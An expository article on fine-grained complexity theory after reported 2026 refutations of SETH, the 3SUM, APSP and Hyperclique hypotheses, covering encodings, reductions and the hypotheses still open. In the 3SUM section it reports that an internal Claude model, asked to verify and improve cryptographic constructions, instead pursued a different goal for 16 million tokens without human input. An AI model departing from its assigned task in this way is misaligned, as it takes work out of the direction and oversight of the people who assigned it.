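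Majdoddin argues that the main obstacle to bringing these numbers down to something usable is the recursion itself, rather than the constants. Anthropic's recursion has to square the number of nodes to reduce the cost per bit by a constant factor, so even a modest reduction takes an astronomically large network. Majdoddin defines a class of algorithms that rewrite a sum and merge nodes on a grid, which includes Anthropic's algorithm and all of Majdoddin's improvements to it, and proves that in this class the cost per edge bit is at least 1/log₂ K for K nodes. No algorithm in the class, however well tuned, can therefore gain anything for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. A related result shows that algorithms that combine two balanced merges of a uniform type cannot reach a running time of 2^(n^(1−c)) for any c > 0, which would be a far greater saving than the one in the theorem.

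Dias and Lima found similar limits for the simplest form of OpenAI's dial method, the one that scores each clause directly. This form takes at least 2^(c√n) steps, for some constant c > 0, on random 3-SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable. It takes superpolynomial time even on the chain (x1 ∨ ¬x2) ∧ (x2 ∨ ¬x3) ∧ …, whose solutions can be counted in linear time.

Both sets of limits apply to particular methods and don't rule out other algorithms. Dias and Lima's limits don't apply to the parity checks or to Appendix D, and Appendix D is also outside Majdoddin's class. Majdoddin identifies one way for an algorithm to fall outside the class, which is to use identities whose terms connect three or more groups of nodes in a single merge. No known construction does this, and Majdoddin argues that it is necessary but not sufficient for a usable algorithm of this type.

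## Which problems became easier, and which bounds only lost their evidence?

Backurs and Indyk's theorem about edit distance is still correct after the refutation of SETH in October 2026. It shows that an algorithm that computes the edit distance between two strings of length N in time O(N^(2-ε)) would give an algorithm that solves k-SAT in time 2^((1-δ)n) for every k, with the same δ > 0 throughout. While SETH stood, most people did not expect such a k-SAT algorithm to exist, so they inferred that the faster edit distance algorithm didn't exist either. Now that the k-SAT algorithm is known to exist, the theorem's conclusion is true whether or not edit distance has a faster algorithm, so the theorem is no longer evidence either way.

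Every bound of the form "if SETH holds, then problem A is hard" is still true, but it gives no evidence about A because its premise is false. Fortnow writes on Computational Complexity that the failure of ETH and SETH "doesn't mean their implications are false". Edit distance, for example, may well need quadratic time.

For fixed clause widths, some of the reductions can no longer lead to a faster satisfiability algorithm. Williams's reduction turns a formula on n variables into two lists of 2^(n/2) vectors. For large enough n, writing down these lists takes longer than the new algorithms take to solve the whole formula, so even a linear-time algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors would not speed up k-SAT.

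Making A itself faster requires a reduction in the opposite direction, from A to satisfiability. With the present running times, this is hopeless for problems that already have polynomial algorithms. Even if the edit distance of two strings of length 1,000 could be expressed as a formula with only 1,000 variables, a satisfiability algorithm with running time 2^(n/√log n) would take about 2^317 steps, assuming a hidden constant of 1. The textbook algorithm for edit distance takes about a million. Only problems whose best known algorithms take exponential time can gain from such a reduction.

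### Which problems pass the test

A problem that exhaustive search solves in about 2^n steps, where n counts vertices, elements or inputs, now has a 2^(o(n)) algorithm if its instances can be rewritten as 3-CNF formulas with O(n) variables. The number of variables can grow slightly faster than linearly. But the new algorithms divide the exponent by only roughly √log n, so an encoding that multiplies the number of variables by log n gives a worse bound than exhaustive search.

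Some problems can be translated into ordinary clauses without adding variables. In 1-in-3-SAT, each constraint requires exactly one of three variables to be true. Five of the eight possible settings violate it, so five clauses, each excluding one of these settings, can replace the constraint. Brunner and colleagues use this translation for every satisfiability problem built from a fixed, finite set of constraint types, so all of these problems became easier.

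Other problems involve some computation, such as counting how many vertices have been chosen. For them the standard tool is the Tseitin encoding, which Grigori Tseitin published in 1968. It turns a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, into a formula by introducing a variable for the output of each gate. For an AND gate with inputs x and y and output z, the clauses are

(¬z ∨ x) ∧ (¬z ∨ y) ∧ (z ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y).

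The first two clauses force z to be false if either input is false, and the third forces z to be true if both are true. An OR gate takes three similar clauses. A final single-variable clause requires the circuit's output to be true.

The circuit for (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ x3 has two gates, so its Tseitin encoding has five variables (x1, x2, x3, z1 and z2) and seven clauses. Five of the eight settings of x1, x2 and x3 make the circuit output true, and the formula has exactly five satisfying assignments, because the inputs determine the value of every gate. The method for splitting wide clauses used to prove that SETH implies ETH doesn't preserve the number of solutions. If all the literals in a five-literal clause are true, the two extra variables can take any values, so one solution becomes four. Since the Tseitin encoding does preserve the count, the new algorithms for counting solutions carry over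 to circuits as well.

Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) state in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* that any circuit with n inputs and g gates of at most two inputs each can be converted into a 3-CNF formula with n + g variables and O(g) clauses. A gate with more inputs can be replaced by a tree of two-input gates, and the resulting number of gates is at most the number of wires in the original circuit. A circuit with n inputs and at most Cn wires, for some constant C, therefore gives a formula with at most (C+1)n variables, and one can decide in time 2^(O(n/√log n)) whether some input makes the circuit output true. Such circuits are a much broader class than k-CNF formulas with linearly many clauses, since their gates can be arranged in any number of layers.

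The encoding also covers CNF formulas with long clauses if the whole formula is short. A formula with L literals in total can be solved in time 2^(O(L/√log L)), an observation that Brunner and colleagues credit to Xiaoyu Li. This improves on 2^n only while L is below a small constant times n√log n. CNF-SAT allows far longer formulas, so the hypothesis for CNF-SAT is still open.

### Hitting Set and its relatives

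The input to Hitting Set is a collection of sets over n elements and a number t, and the task is to choose at most t elements so that every set contains at least one of them. Cygan and colleagues showed in 2012 that, under SETH, no algorithm runs in time O((2 − ε)^n) with the same constant ε > 0 for every bound on the size of the sets. A short proof now shows that this lower bound is false.

To express Hitting Set as a formula, we use one variable per element, true if the element is chosen. The set {1, 2, 5} becomes the clause (x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x5), so if all sets have size at most k, these clauses have width at most k. The formula must also require that at most t of these variables are true. A full adder is a circuit of five gates that takes three bits and returns their sum as a two-bit number. Each adder reduces the number of bits still to be added by one, so about n adders, or 5n gates, count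 the chosen elements, and a few more gates compare the count with t. The resulting formula has about 6n variables, no matter how many sets there are. For every fixed k, Hitting Set therefore takes time 2^(o(n)).

If the sets can be arbitrarily large, the clauses can be too, and the argument fails.

Vertex Cover is Hitting Set with sets of size 2, because the chosen vertices have to touch every edge. The vertices outside a cover form an independent set, and an independent set is a clique in the graph with edges and non-edges swapped. Vertex Cover, Independent Set and Clique therefore all have subexponential algorithms, on dense graphs as well as sparse ones. So does 3-colouring, where two bits per vertex are enough to encode the colours. The problems in the equivalence that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane proved in 2001, which was once an argument for ETH, have now become easier.

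Max-3-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible, became somewhat easier. A circuit can count the satisfied clauses with O(m) gates, so there is an improvement when m is proportional to n. In a dense formula m can be close to n^3, and sparsification doesn't help, because it preserves the assignments that satisfy every clause but not the number of clauses that other assignments satisfy. Fischer handled dense formulas with the algorithm for cliques in hypergraphs, which solves Max-h-SAT for every fixed width h in time 2^((1-δ)n), up to a polynomial factor, where δ > 0 depends on h. Nobody had previously beaten exhaustive search for any h ≥ 3. The algorithm reduces the exponent by a fixed fraction for each h, so its running time is still exponential.

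"Easier" in all these cases refers only to growth rates, since the new algorithms are useless in practice.

### Why Subset Sum and Travelling Salesman gain nothing

Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of n given whole numbers add up to a given target. There are 2^n selections, and the best known algorithm takes about 2^(n/2) steps. A formula that encodes the problem needs only one variable per number to describe a selection, but it also has to check the sum.

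The hard instances have numbers of about n bits; for much shorter numbers, dynamic programming is faster. Adding n such numbers with a circuit of full adders takes up to about 5n² gates. For 100 numbers of 100 bits, the formula encoding the circuit would have around 50,000 variables, while the old algorithm needs only about 2^50 steps. In general, the exponent in the time to solve the formula would be around n²/√log n, far above the old algorithm's n/2.

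The Travelling Salesman Problem is to find the shortest tour through n cities, and dynamic programming solves it in roughly 2^n steps. Translating the problem into a formula doesn't improve on this, because encoding a tour takes too many variables. The cities can be visited in n! orders, so giving each order its own assignment takes at least log₂(n!) variables, which is about n log n. For 20 cities, that is 62 variables. Dividing an exponent of n log n by √log n leaves n√log n, which is still more than n. This count also leaves out any variables needed to add up the distances.

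The same logarithmic factor arises in problems about connected structures. The usual way to express that a set of vertices is connected is to describe a tree inside it and number each vertex by its distance from the root, which takes about log n bits per vertex. Vertex Cover became easier, but Connected Vertex Cover, which also requires the chosen vertices to be connected, apparently did not. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (Gaspers, 2026) gives a randomized O(1.6444^n)-time algorithm for Connected Vertex Cover. The paper appeared after the refutation but uses a different method.

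A more compact encoding might still make the October algorithms useful for some of these problems. Fortnow points out that covering all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(o(1))), because reductions from other NP problems may increase the number of variables from n to any fixed power of n. The October algorithms are far slower than that.

### A faster simulation of guessing

The extra logarithm could also have prevented a more general application. A nondeterministic Turing machine is an idealised computer that can guess a bit at each step and accepts its input if some sequence of guesses leads to acceptance. An ordinary, deterministic machine can simulate t steps of it in time 2^(O(t)) by trying every sequence of guesses. Richard Lipton conjectured that time 2^(εt) is possible for every ε > 0, but earlier work had only improved the constant in the exponent.

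For machines with several tapes, writing the machine's whole computation as a 3-CNF formula and running the new satisfiability algorithm on it takes longer than trying all the guesses. Even the most compact known translation produces about t log t variables, so the algorithm takes time 2^(O(t√log t)).

Strassle and Subercaseaux avoid this by dividing the t steps into periods of b steps and the tapes into blocks of b cells. They use an older result to ensure that the machine's heads change blocks only at the end of a period. Each head can then go one block left, go one block right or stay, which gives 2^(O(t/b)) possible patterns of moves, and the simulation tries every one. The pattern determines which earlier period last changed each block, so a separate circuit of O(b log b) gates can check each period. With t/b periods, the Tseitin encoding gives O(t log b) variables instead of O(t log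 t).

If b is about √log t, the number of patterns is small enough and log b is only about log log t. This leaves an extra factor log log t in the exponent. Strassle and Subercaseaux remove it by leaving the circuits as they are and using the algorithm in OpenAI's Appendix D, which accepts larger constraints than clauses. Their theorem is

NTIME[t] ⊆ DTIME[2^(O(t/√log t))],

meaning that a deterministic machine can do in time 2^(O(t/√log t)) whatever a nondeterministic machine with several tapes does in time t. This proves Lipton's conjecture and improves on Subercaseaux's first version, which had a factor (log log t)³ in the exponent. For machines with a single tape, a bound of 2^(O(√t)) had been known for decades.

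The theorem doesn't give a faster algorithm for Travelling Salesman. The time t includes reading the input, and a table of distances between n cities has about n² entries, so the simulation takes at least about 2^(n²/√log n) steps.

Strassle and Subercaseaux also note that Lipton's conjecture fails if the machines can query a random oracle, a black box that returns a random but fixed bit for each query. In that setting, a simulation can do little better than query the oracle on every possible guess. The new proof depends on being able to examine and rearrange the individual steps of the computation.

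### Is the old research void?

Brunner and colleagues quote and dispute a *WIRED* headline of 29 October 2026 that declared "decades of computer science research 'irrelevant'". They argue that most bounds based on ETH survive with slightly smaller exponents if one replaces ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. Under SH, satisfiability on inputs of length L cannot be solved in time 2^(L^(1-ε)) for any ε > 0, and the October algorithms are too slow to refute this. For example, ETH implied that no algorithm could find a cycle through all n vertices of a planar graph in time 2^(o(√n)), and SH still rules out time 2^(n^(1/2-ε)) for any ε > 0.

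Refuting SETH does not refute ETH, but ETH is too weak to rule out a truly subquadratic algorithm for edit distance. It permits satisfiability algorithms that take time 2^(0.95n), and the edit distance algorithm would imply nothing stronger. The reductions from k-SAT are therefore no longer evidence that quadratic algorithms are optimal. The same papers remain relevant because they also relate polynomial-time problems to each other. A truly subquadratic algorithm for edit distance would still give one for Orthogonal Vectors, and whether such an algorithm is plausible doesn't depend on SETH alone.

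Fischer takes a more relaxed view, in which hypotheses "mark the current frontier of our algorithmic knowledge" and are not dogmas. If a faster algorithm would refute a hypothesis, Fischer recommends trying to refute the hypothesis first, and considers success good news because it reopens the problem. SETH fits this description only in part. Researchers did refute it first, but their method has not led to a faster algorithm for edit distance, and the reduction gives no hint of how to find one. They have also lost their explanation of why the search for better algorithms had failed. Chukhin, in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, concludes that the refutations make lower bounds that don't depend on any hypothesis more important.

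### Sorting the results

The results that people derived from SETH now fall into three groups:

1. Problems now faster. The bound is false, because a linear encoding carries the new algorithms over to the problem. Hitting Set with sets of bounded size is an example.
2. Bounds with another basis. The bound, perhaps in a weaker form, also follows from a hypothesis that is still open. Pǎtraşcu and Williams's bound for k-Dominating Set belongs here, since their reduction accepts clauses of any width and so works from the CNF-SAT hypothesis.
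3. Bounds with none. No faster algorithm is known, but no open hypothesis about satisfiability is known to imply the bound either. Reductions that need sparsification, and with it a fixed clause width, are the usual candidates.

A bound in the third group can move to the second if somebody finds a new reduction or if researchers decide to assume the bound itself. Szeider has already proposed assuming one bound that was based on ETH, for k × k Clique. In this problem, the vertices form a grid with k rows and k columns, and the task is to find a clique with one vertex in each row. ETH implied that no algorithm does this in 2^(o(k log k)) time. SH doesn't imply this because, as Brunner and colleagues explain, even a 2^(O(k)) algorithm would only solve 3-SAT in time 2^(O(s/log s)), where s is the number of variables plus clauses. SH allows that, although for formulas with linearly many clauses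 it would be faster than either of the October algorithms.

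## Did the other core hypotheses of the field survive?

Edit distance and the other problems that lost their SETH-based bounds might have found new support elsewhere in fine-grained complexity. The field had also built lower bounds on three problems that have nothing to do with formulas:

- **3SUM**: given n integers, decide whether three of them add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes O(n^2) time, and the hypothesis was that no algorithm is truly subquadratic.
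- **All-Pairs Shortest Paths (APSP)**: given a graph with n vertices, weighted edges and no negative cycles, find the distance between every two vertices. The textbook algorithm takes O(n^3) time, and the hypothesis ruled out O(n^(3-ε)) for every ε > 0.
- **Hyperclique**: in an h-uniform hypergraph, each hyperedge joins h vertices instead of two. The task is to find k vertices such that any h of them form a hyperedge. Exhaustive search takes O(n^k) time, and the hypothesis ruled out O(n^(k-ε)) for all k > h ≥ 3.

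All three hypotheses are false. 3SUM and APSP fell in October 2026, shortly before ETH, and Hyperclique fell in the weeks after it.

Much of the evidence for the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses had been that many people had tried and failed to find substantially faster algorithms. Bill Gasarch made this point in notes from about 2024, published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). For satisfiability there is also the Cook–Levin theorem, which implies that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Gasarch wanted a similar theorem for 3SUM but doubted that one was possible.

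### 3SUM and shortest paths

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) solves 3SUM in O(n^1.9992) time and APSP in O(n^2.9995) time, for integers of polynomial size. Anthropic's model Claude found the underlying algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version of Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on the difficulty of finding cliques of total weight zero. Claude instead developed an algorithm for finding such cliques, in a session with 16 million tokens of output and no human input. Anthropic shared it in September 2026 with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who simplified and strengthened it and worked out further consequences. Claude later verified the main results in Lean.

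Both problems reduce to Exact Triangle, the problem of deciding whether a weighted graph contains a triangle of total weight zero, which in turn reduces to a matrix problem. Let X be a matrix with N rows and D columns and Y a matrix with D rows and N columns, where D is at most N^(1/18). The reduction needs only N^2/√D of the N^2 entries of the product XY. Computing these one at a time takes D multiplications each, or N^2·√D in total. An algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 computes the whole product in slightly more than N^2 steps. The new algorithm computes the needed entries in O(N^2/D^0.063) steps, which is fewer than the number of entries in the product.

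Coppersmith's algorithm applies a small algebraic identity recursively, which produces a tree of calls with the multiplications at its leaves. The new algorithm skips every branch that contributes to no needed entry. This helps because each entry has only one leaf to itself and shares the rest with many others, so all the needed entries together use only about N^2/D^(1/18) leaves. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried and failed to exploit other matrix multiplication identities in a similar way.

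For a million integers, n^2 is only about 1% larger than n^1.9992, and the constants hidden in the O are enormous. *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172 and lossless reductions* (2026) has since lowered the exponents slightly, to 1.9945 for 3SUM and 2.9945 for APSP. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) simplifies the argument by shortening the matrix part. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) replaces that part for 3SUM with dynamic programming and inclusion–exclusion, which also makes the argument easier to follow.

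Their approach also extends to k-SUM, the problem of finding k numbers among n that add up to zero. The standard algorithm takes about n^⌈k/2⌉ time, and they improve on this by a power of n for every odd k. For even k ≥ 4, the corresponding hypothesis is still open.

These refutations directly affected polynomial-time problems much more than the refutation of SETH did. Many problems are equivalent to APSP, with reductions in both directions, so a faster algorithm for one speeds up all of them. Truly subcubic algorithms now exist for the radius of a weighted graph and the edit distance between two labelled trees, and the knapsack problem with capacity t can be solved in roughly n + t^(2-δ) time for some δ > 0.

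The refutation did not lead to faster algorithms for problems that are only known to be at least as hard as 3SUM. For example, the best known time for deciding whether three of n points in the plane lie on a line is still O(n^2). *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) tried to base lower bounds for such problems on the k-AP hypothesis instead, which states that for k ≥ 4 no truly subquadratic algorithm can decide whether a set of whole numbers between 0 and N contains k equally spaced ones. The hyperclique algorithms refuted that hypothesis too, because a known reduction turns finding such a progression into finding a k-clique in a hypergraph with about N^(2/k) vertices.

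### Why people believed in Hyperclique

For ordinary graphs, fast matrix multiplication finds cliques much faster than exhaustive search. The Hyperclique hypothesis stated that nothing similar works once h is at least 3. The smallest case is to find four vertices in a 3-uniform hypergraph such that all four triples among them are hyperedges. Let A, B, C and D be arrays that contain a 1 for each hyperedge and a 0 for every other triple. Counting the cliques then means computing

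Σ A_xyz · B_xyw · C_xzw · D_yzw,

where x, y, z and w each run over all n vertices. If each variable occurred in only two of the four factors, a few matrix multiplications would give the answer. Here each occurs in three.

Two theorems suggested that algebra could not help. Lincoln, Vassilevska Williams and Williams, who proposed the hypothesis in 2018, proved that an algorithm in the style of Strassen's matrix multiplication needs n^4 products to compute this sum. Such an algorithm adds up products of four factors, each a linear combination of the entries of one array.

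With four arrays, however, an algorithm can also multiply two intermediate results that each depend on two arrays. Fischer illustrates the difference with (Σ a_i·b_i)(Σ c_j·d_j). Computing the two sums first takes 2n+1 multiplications, but writing the expression as a list of four-factor products requires n^2 products. Austrin, Kaski and Kubjas therefore studied a more powerful class of algorithms that combine the arrays in a fixed order, such as (AB)(CD). They proved that these also take at least on the order of n^4 steps.

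Fischer's algorithm changes the order from one part of the sum to another, so neither theorem applies to it. Fischer credits the result almost entirely to AI, saying that a ChatGPT model found it and a Claude model refined it.

### How the hyperclique algorithm works

The algorithm treats every entry of the four arrays A, B, C and D as a small matrix, at first of size 1 × 1. Later the matrices have size a × c in A, c × b in B, b × c in C and c × a in D.

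1. Choose a large constant q, write y and z in base q, and split the sum according to their last digits. This gives q^2 smaller sums and no saving yet.
2. Apply the swap identity, the same signed rearrangement that appears in Anthropic's ETH paper. It regroups the q^2 sums into q main terms and q(q−1)/2 corrections. In each main term the dimension a grows by a factor of q, and in each correction c doubles.
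3. Do the same for x and w, with b in place of a, and keep alternating until each variable has only √n possible values.
4. Evaluate each remaining sum as (AB)(CD) or as (BC)(DA), whichever is cheaper. Large values of c favour (AB)(CD), and large values of a and b favour (BC)(DA).

With Strassen's method, the cheaper order takes time proportional to at most (abc)^0.98 instead of abc. A round of splitting divides the number of combinations of x, y, z and w in each sum by q^2, so it makes progress only if the total of the running times (abc)^0.98 grows by a factor of less than q^2. The main terms contribute q · q^0.98 = q^1.98 to this factor, which is negligible compared with q^2 if q is large enough. The corrections contribute about (q^2/2) · 2^0.98, or 0.986q^2. Fischer takes q = 2^400, which makes the total about 0.99q^2.

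Each round therefore saves about 1%. The number of rounds is proportional to log n, so together they save a small power of n, and the total time is O(n^3.99999). But n must be at least 2^800 before the recursion can run once for each pair of variables. Fischer did not try to optimise the constants and notes that current matrix multiplication bounds and a more careful analysis give n^3.9583. For larger h, the algorithm works by induction, using the algorithm for h−1 in place of matrix multiplication.

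Two other groups, also using AI, posted refutations of the hyperclique hypothesis. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, give two different proofs that the smallest case can be solved in O(n^3.957) time. Alman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force*, beat exhaustive search for k-cliques in (k−1)-uniform hypergraphs for every fixed k.

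### What this does to Max-3-SAT

The strongest complexity-theoretic argument for Hyperclique had been that a faster algorithm would also speed up Max-3-SAT. That argument now works in the opposite direction. The reduction splits the n variables into four groups and creates a vertex for each of the 2^(n/4) assignments to each group. Every clause involves at most three groups, so the reduction allots it to a triple of groups that contains all its variables. It then guesses how many of the clauses allotted to each triple an optimal assignment satisfies, which takes polynomially many guesses. Three partial assignments form a hyperedge exactly when they satisfy the guessed number of clauses for their triple. Four vertices, one from each group, form a clique exactly when the combined assignment matches all four guesses.

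With N = 2^(n/4), an N^3.957 algorithm takes about 2^(0.99n) time. The previous record, set by Alman, Chan and Williams in 2016, saved a factor smaller than 2^(δn) for every δ > 0. The method behind the N^3.957 algorithm also works for Max-h-SAT at every fixed width h, which refutes the hypothesis that Max-h-SAT needs nearly 2^n time.

Fischer notes that, for every k > 2h, finding a k-clique of minimum or zero total weight in an h-uniform hypergraph now also takes polynomially less time than exhaustive search. The presumed difficulty of these problems had been part of the case for the OV conjecture.

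For other problems, the refutation removed the lower bounds without giving faster algorithms. For instance, Künnemann had used Hyperclique to show that computing the volume covered by n boxes in three dimensions takes nearly n^1.5 time, which matches the best known algorithm.

### The hedge

In 2015 Abboud, Vassilevska Williams and Yu proposed a weaker assumption in case one of these hypotheses failed: that at least one of SETH, the 3SUM hypothesis and the APSP hypothesis is true. They considered this much safer than assuming any single one, because nobody knew of a formal connection between the three. They used it to derive cubic lower bounds for problems about triangles in coloured graphs, and bounds for graphs that change over time. All three hypotheses are now known to be false, so this assumption is false too.

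Some of the assumption's consequences are more likely to hold than the assumption itself. One is the hardness of Triangle Collection, the problem of deciding whether, in a graph with coloured vertices, every set of three colours occurs on some triangle. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that their technique does not appear to work for this problem, and its connection to satisfiability is still a reason to think it is hard.

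To see why, split the variables of a formula into three groups and give each of the 2^(n/3) assignments to a group its own colour. For every clause that a partial assignment leaves unsatisfied, create a vertex with that assignment's colour. Then join vertices from different groups that belong to the same clause. Three colours from different groups occur on a triangle exactly when some clause fails under the combined assignment. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable exactly when all such triples occur. (A few extra vertices per colour take care of triples with two colours from the same group.)

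This graph has at most about m · 2^(n/3) vertices, regardless of clause width. A truly subcubic algorithm for Triangle Collection would therefore refute the CNF-SAT hypothesis, which is still open. The 2015 assumption failed, but replacing SETH with the CNF-SAT hypothesis preserves this bound.

### Nondeterministic and quantum versions of SETH

Before the refutations, researchers wondered why nobody could derive the 3SUM hypothesis from SETH. Carmosino and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2016, based on how long it takes to check a proof. A satisfying assignment is a short proof that a formula is satisfiable, but no comparably short proof of unsatisfiability is known in general. Their Nondeterministic SETH (NSETH) states that checking proofs of unsatisfiability takes essentially 2^n time, whatever form the proofs take.

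For 3SUM on N numbers, by contrast, there are proofs that can be checked in about N^1.5 time, both when a solution exists and when none does. Suppose a deterministic reduction turned a formula with n variables into a 3SUM instance with 2^(n/2) numbers. A proof that the instance has no solution would then also prove the formula unsatisfiable, and could be checked in about 2^(0.75n) time. NSETH therefore rules out deterministic fine-grained reductions from satisfiability to 3SUM, and a similar argument applies to APSP.

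For clauses of fixed width, the October algorithms refute NSETH, because they decide satisfiability in time 2^(o(n)) without needing a proof to check. The version for clauses of any width is still open and, if true, still rules out reductions from CNF-SAT to 3SUM. Even without NSETH, such a reduction would be surprising now, because together with the new 3SUM algorithm it would refute the CNF-SAT hypothesis. In 2016, Williams had already refuted a variant of NSETH in which the checker may use random numbers, by finding proofs that such a checker can verify in about 2^(n/2) time.

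Quantum SETH instead accounts for the faster search that quantum computers allow. Grover's algorithm searches all assignments to n variables in about 2^(n/2) steps. Under the hypothesis, for every ε > 0 there is a clause width at which no quantum algorithm decides satisfiability in time 2^((1-ε)n/2). On 11 November, Deshpande and Mishra (2026) still assumed it in *Uniform Quantum Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness of Arithmetized k-Orthogonal Vectors* to show that finding an orthogonal combination of k vectors, one from each of k lists of length n, takes a quantum computer nearly n^(k/2) time for k ≥ 3.

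The October algorithms refute this hypothesis as well, since a quantum computer can run any classical algorithm with little slowdown. Deshpande and Mishra's main theorem depends less on the hypothesis. It shows that if the problem for k lists is hard for quantum computers in the worst case, then evaluating a related polynomial is hard on average. One can assume this worst-case hardness directly, and the October algorithms do not refute it.

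### What is still standing

Chukhin notes that the algorithms of October 2026 are not known to find a clique of size k in time f(k)·n^(o(k)). ETH used to rule this out. Translating the clique problem into a formula doesn't help, because a formula that describes a graph with n vertices can need on the order of n^2 variables. The new algorithms would then take far longer than n^k steps for any fixed k.

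The constant in the exponent has fallen, however. The standard method takes about n^(ωk/3) time, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. OpenAI's recent bound ω ≤ 9/4 lowers this from about n^(0.79k) to n^(0.75k). A hypothesis that the exponent must grow in proportion to k is therefore safer than one that specifies the exact constant.

The other major hypothesis to survive is the Online Matrix-Vector (OMv) conjecture. An algorithm receives an n × n matrix of zeros and ones, which it may preprocess in polynomial time, and then n vectors one after another. It must multiply the matrix by each vector before it sees the next. The conjecture is that this takes n^(3-o(1)) time in total. If all the vectors were available at the start, they would form a second matrix and fast matrix multiplication would apply, so the difficulty comes from receiving them one at a time. Many lower bounds for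 graphs that change over time rely on OMv. Abboud, Akmal and colleagues (2026) know of the refutations and still assume OMv in *Lower Bounds for Structured OMv, APSP, and Triangle Detection*.

Some variants of OMv have been refuted. In the simplest "hinted" version, the matrix has n rows and t columns, and the algorithm sees a list of n vectors of length t before it learns which of them to multiply by the matrix. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refute the conjecture for this version when t is below about n^0.12, and two related conjectures under similar conditions. These refutations don't affect the main lower bounds based on the conjectures, which are for maintaining the inverse of a changing matrix, because those bounds use t around n^0.53. But Abboud and colleagues mention that faster algorithms for this inverse problem have since been found too, so those bounds need to be re-examined.

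Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggest two replacements for the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. One is that deciding which edges of a sparse graph with m edges lie in a triangle takes m^(4/3-o(1)) time. This is a promising candidate because their algorithm works only when one part of the graph is much smaller than the others, and many of the old reductions produce graphs whose parts have similar sizes.

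Their other suggestion is to restrict the old hypotheses to "combinatorial" algorithms, roughly those that avoid fast matrix multiplication. The restricted hypothesis already looks doubtful for 3SUM, because the algorithm by Chan and colleagues doesn't use matrix multiplication, though they leave readers to decide whether it counts as combinatorial.

### Would smaller exponents help?

Gasarch proposes on the Computational Complexity blog to keep the hypotheses but with weaker lower bounds. One could conjecture that 3SUM has no O(n^(1.5-ε)) algorithm for any ε > 0, that APSP takes about n^2.5 time, and that for some c between 0 and 1 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c). Gasarch adds that the new 3SUM conjecture would last only until AI finds an O(n^1.499999) algorithm.

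How much of a lower bound the new conjecture preserves depends on the reduction. It works reasonably well for the problem of deciding whether any three of n given points lie on a line. The reduction from 3SUM replaces each number a with the point (a, a^3), and three different numbers add up to zero exactly when their points lie on a line. The reduction doesn't change the size of the instance, so the new conjecture would give a lower bound of nearly n^1.5. But the best known algorithm takes n^2 time, and the bound would no longer explain why nobody has found a faster one.

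When a reduction makes many calls, the bound can disappear. The standard reduction from APSP to finding a triangle of negative total weight makes about n^2 calls on graphs with n^(1/3) vertices each. Reading one of these graphs takes up to n^(2/3) time, so reading all of them takes up to about n^2.67. Even a linear-time triangle algorithm would therefore be consistent with a lower bound of n^2.5 for APSP. The old hypothesis gave a cubic lower bound for the triangle problem because it ruled out any saving for APSP.

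The 3-SAT version would preserve more, but some bounds would be weaker. Proofs could no longer begin with the sparsification lemma, because applying it takes 2^(εn) time, which exceeds the conjectured bound. Without it, the reduction to Independent Set can produce graphs with on the order of n^3 vertices, so it would prove that Independent Set on N vertices takes more than 2^(N^b) time only for b < c/3. The restated conjecture implies nothing about edit distance, and neither did ETH.

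## Which assumptions about satisfiability are still open, and how much can they replace?

Instead of lowering exponents, one can look for hypotheses about satisfiability that still imply some of the lost bounds and that the October algorithms don't contradict. The closest to SETH is the CNF-SAT hypothesis, which says that no algorithm decides the satisfiability of formulas with clauses of any width in time 2^((1-ε)n) · poly(m), for any ε > 0. Nobody has shown that this hypothesis implies SETH. Because SETH is false, such a proof would refute the CNF-SAT hypothesis too.

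Brunner and colleagues point out that the hypothesis would be trivial without the polynomial factor in m. In a clause, each variable can appear plain, appear negated or be absent, so there are 3^n possible clauses, and just reading a formula can take longer than 2^n steps. The polynomial factor makes such large formulas irrelevant. If m is at least 2^(n/10), for instance, then m^10 is at least 2^n, so exhaustive search is already fast enough, and the hard formulas must have fewer clauses than that.

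### Shortening wide clauses

Wide clauses are less of an obstacle than they seem, because an algorithm can shorten them by branching. Rainer Schuler used this idea in 2005. Choose a width k. As long as some clause has more than k literals, look at its first k literals and try two cases:

- At least one of them is true. Keep these k literals and delete the rest of the clause.
- All of them are false. This fixes the values of k variables.

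With k = 2, the clause (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) becomes (a ∨ b) in one branch. In the other, a and b are false and (c ∨ d ∨ e) remains, which is still too wide. The branching continues until every clause has width at most k.

It produces fewer formulas than one might expect. Along any path through the tree of choices, the first case occurs at most m times, because each time it permanently deals with one wide clause. The second occurs at most n/k times, because each time it uses up k variables. The number of formulas at the end is therefore at most the number of ways to arrange m steps of one type and n/k of the other, which is at most

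2^((n/k) · log₂(e(mk/n + 1))), where e ≈ 2.718.

For a formula with m = 10n clauses, this is about 2^(0.114n) formulas when k = 100 and 2^(0.015n) when k = 1,000. The logarithm grows much more slowly than k, so for any ε > 0, a large enough fixed k brings the count below 2^(εn). The October algorithms then solve each k-CNF formula in time 2^(o(n)). So for every constant c and every δ > 0, CNF-SAT with at most cn clauses can be solved in time 2^(δn), even if some clauses contain all n variables.

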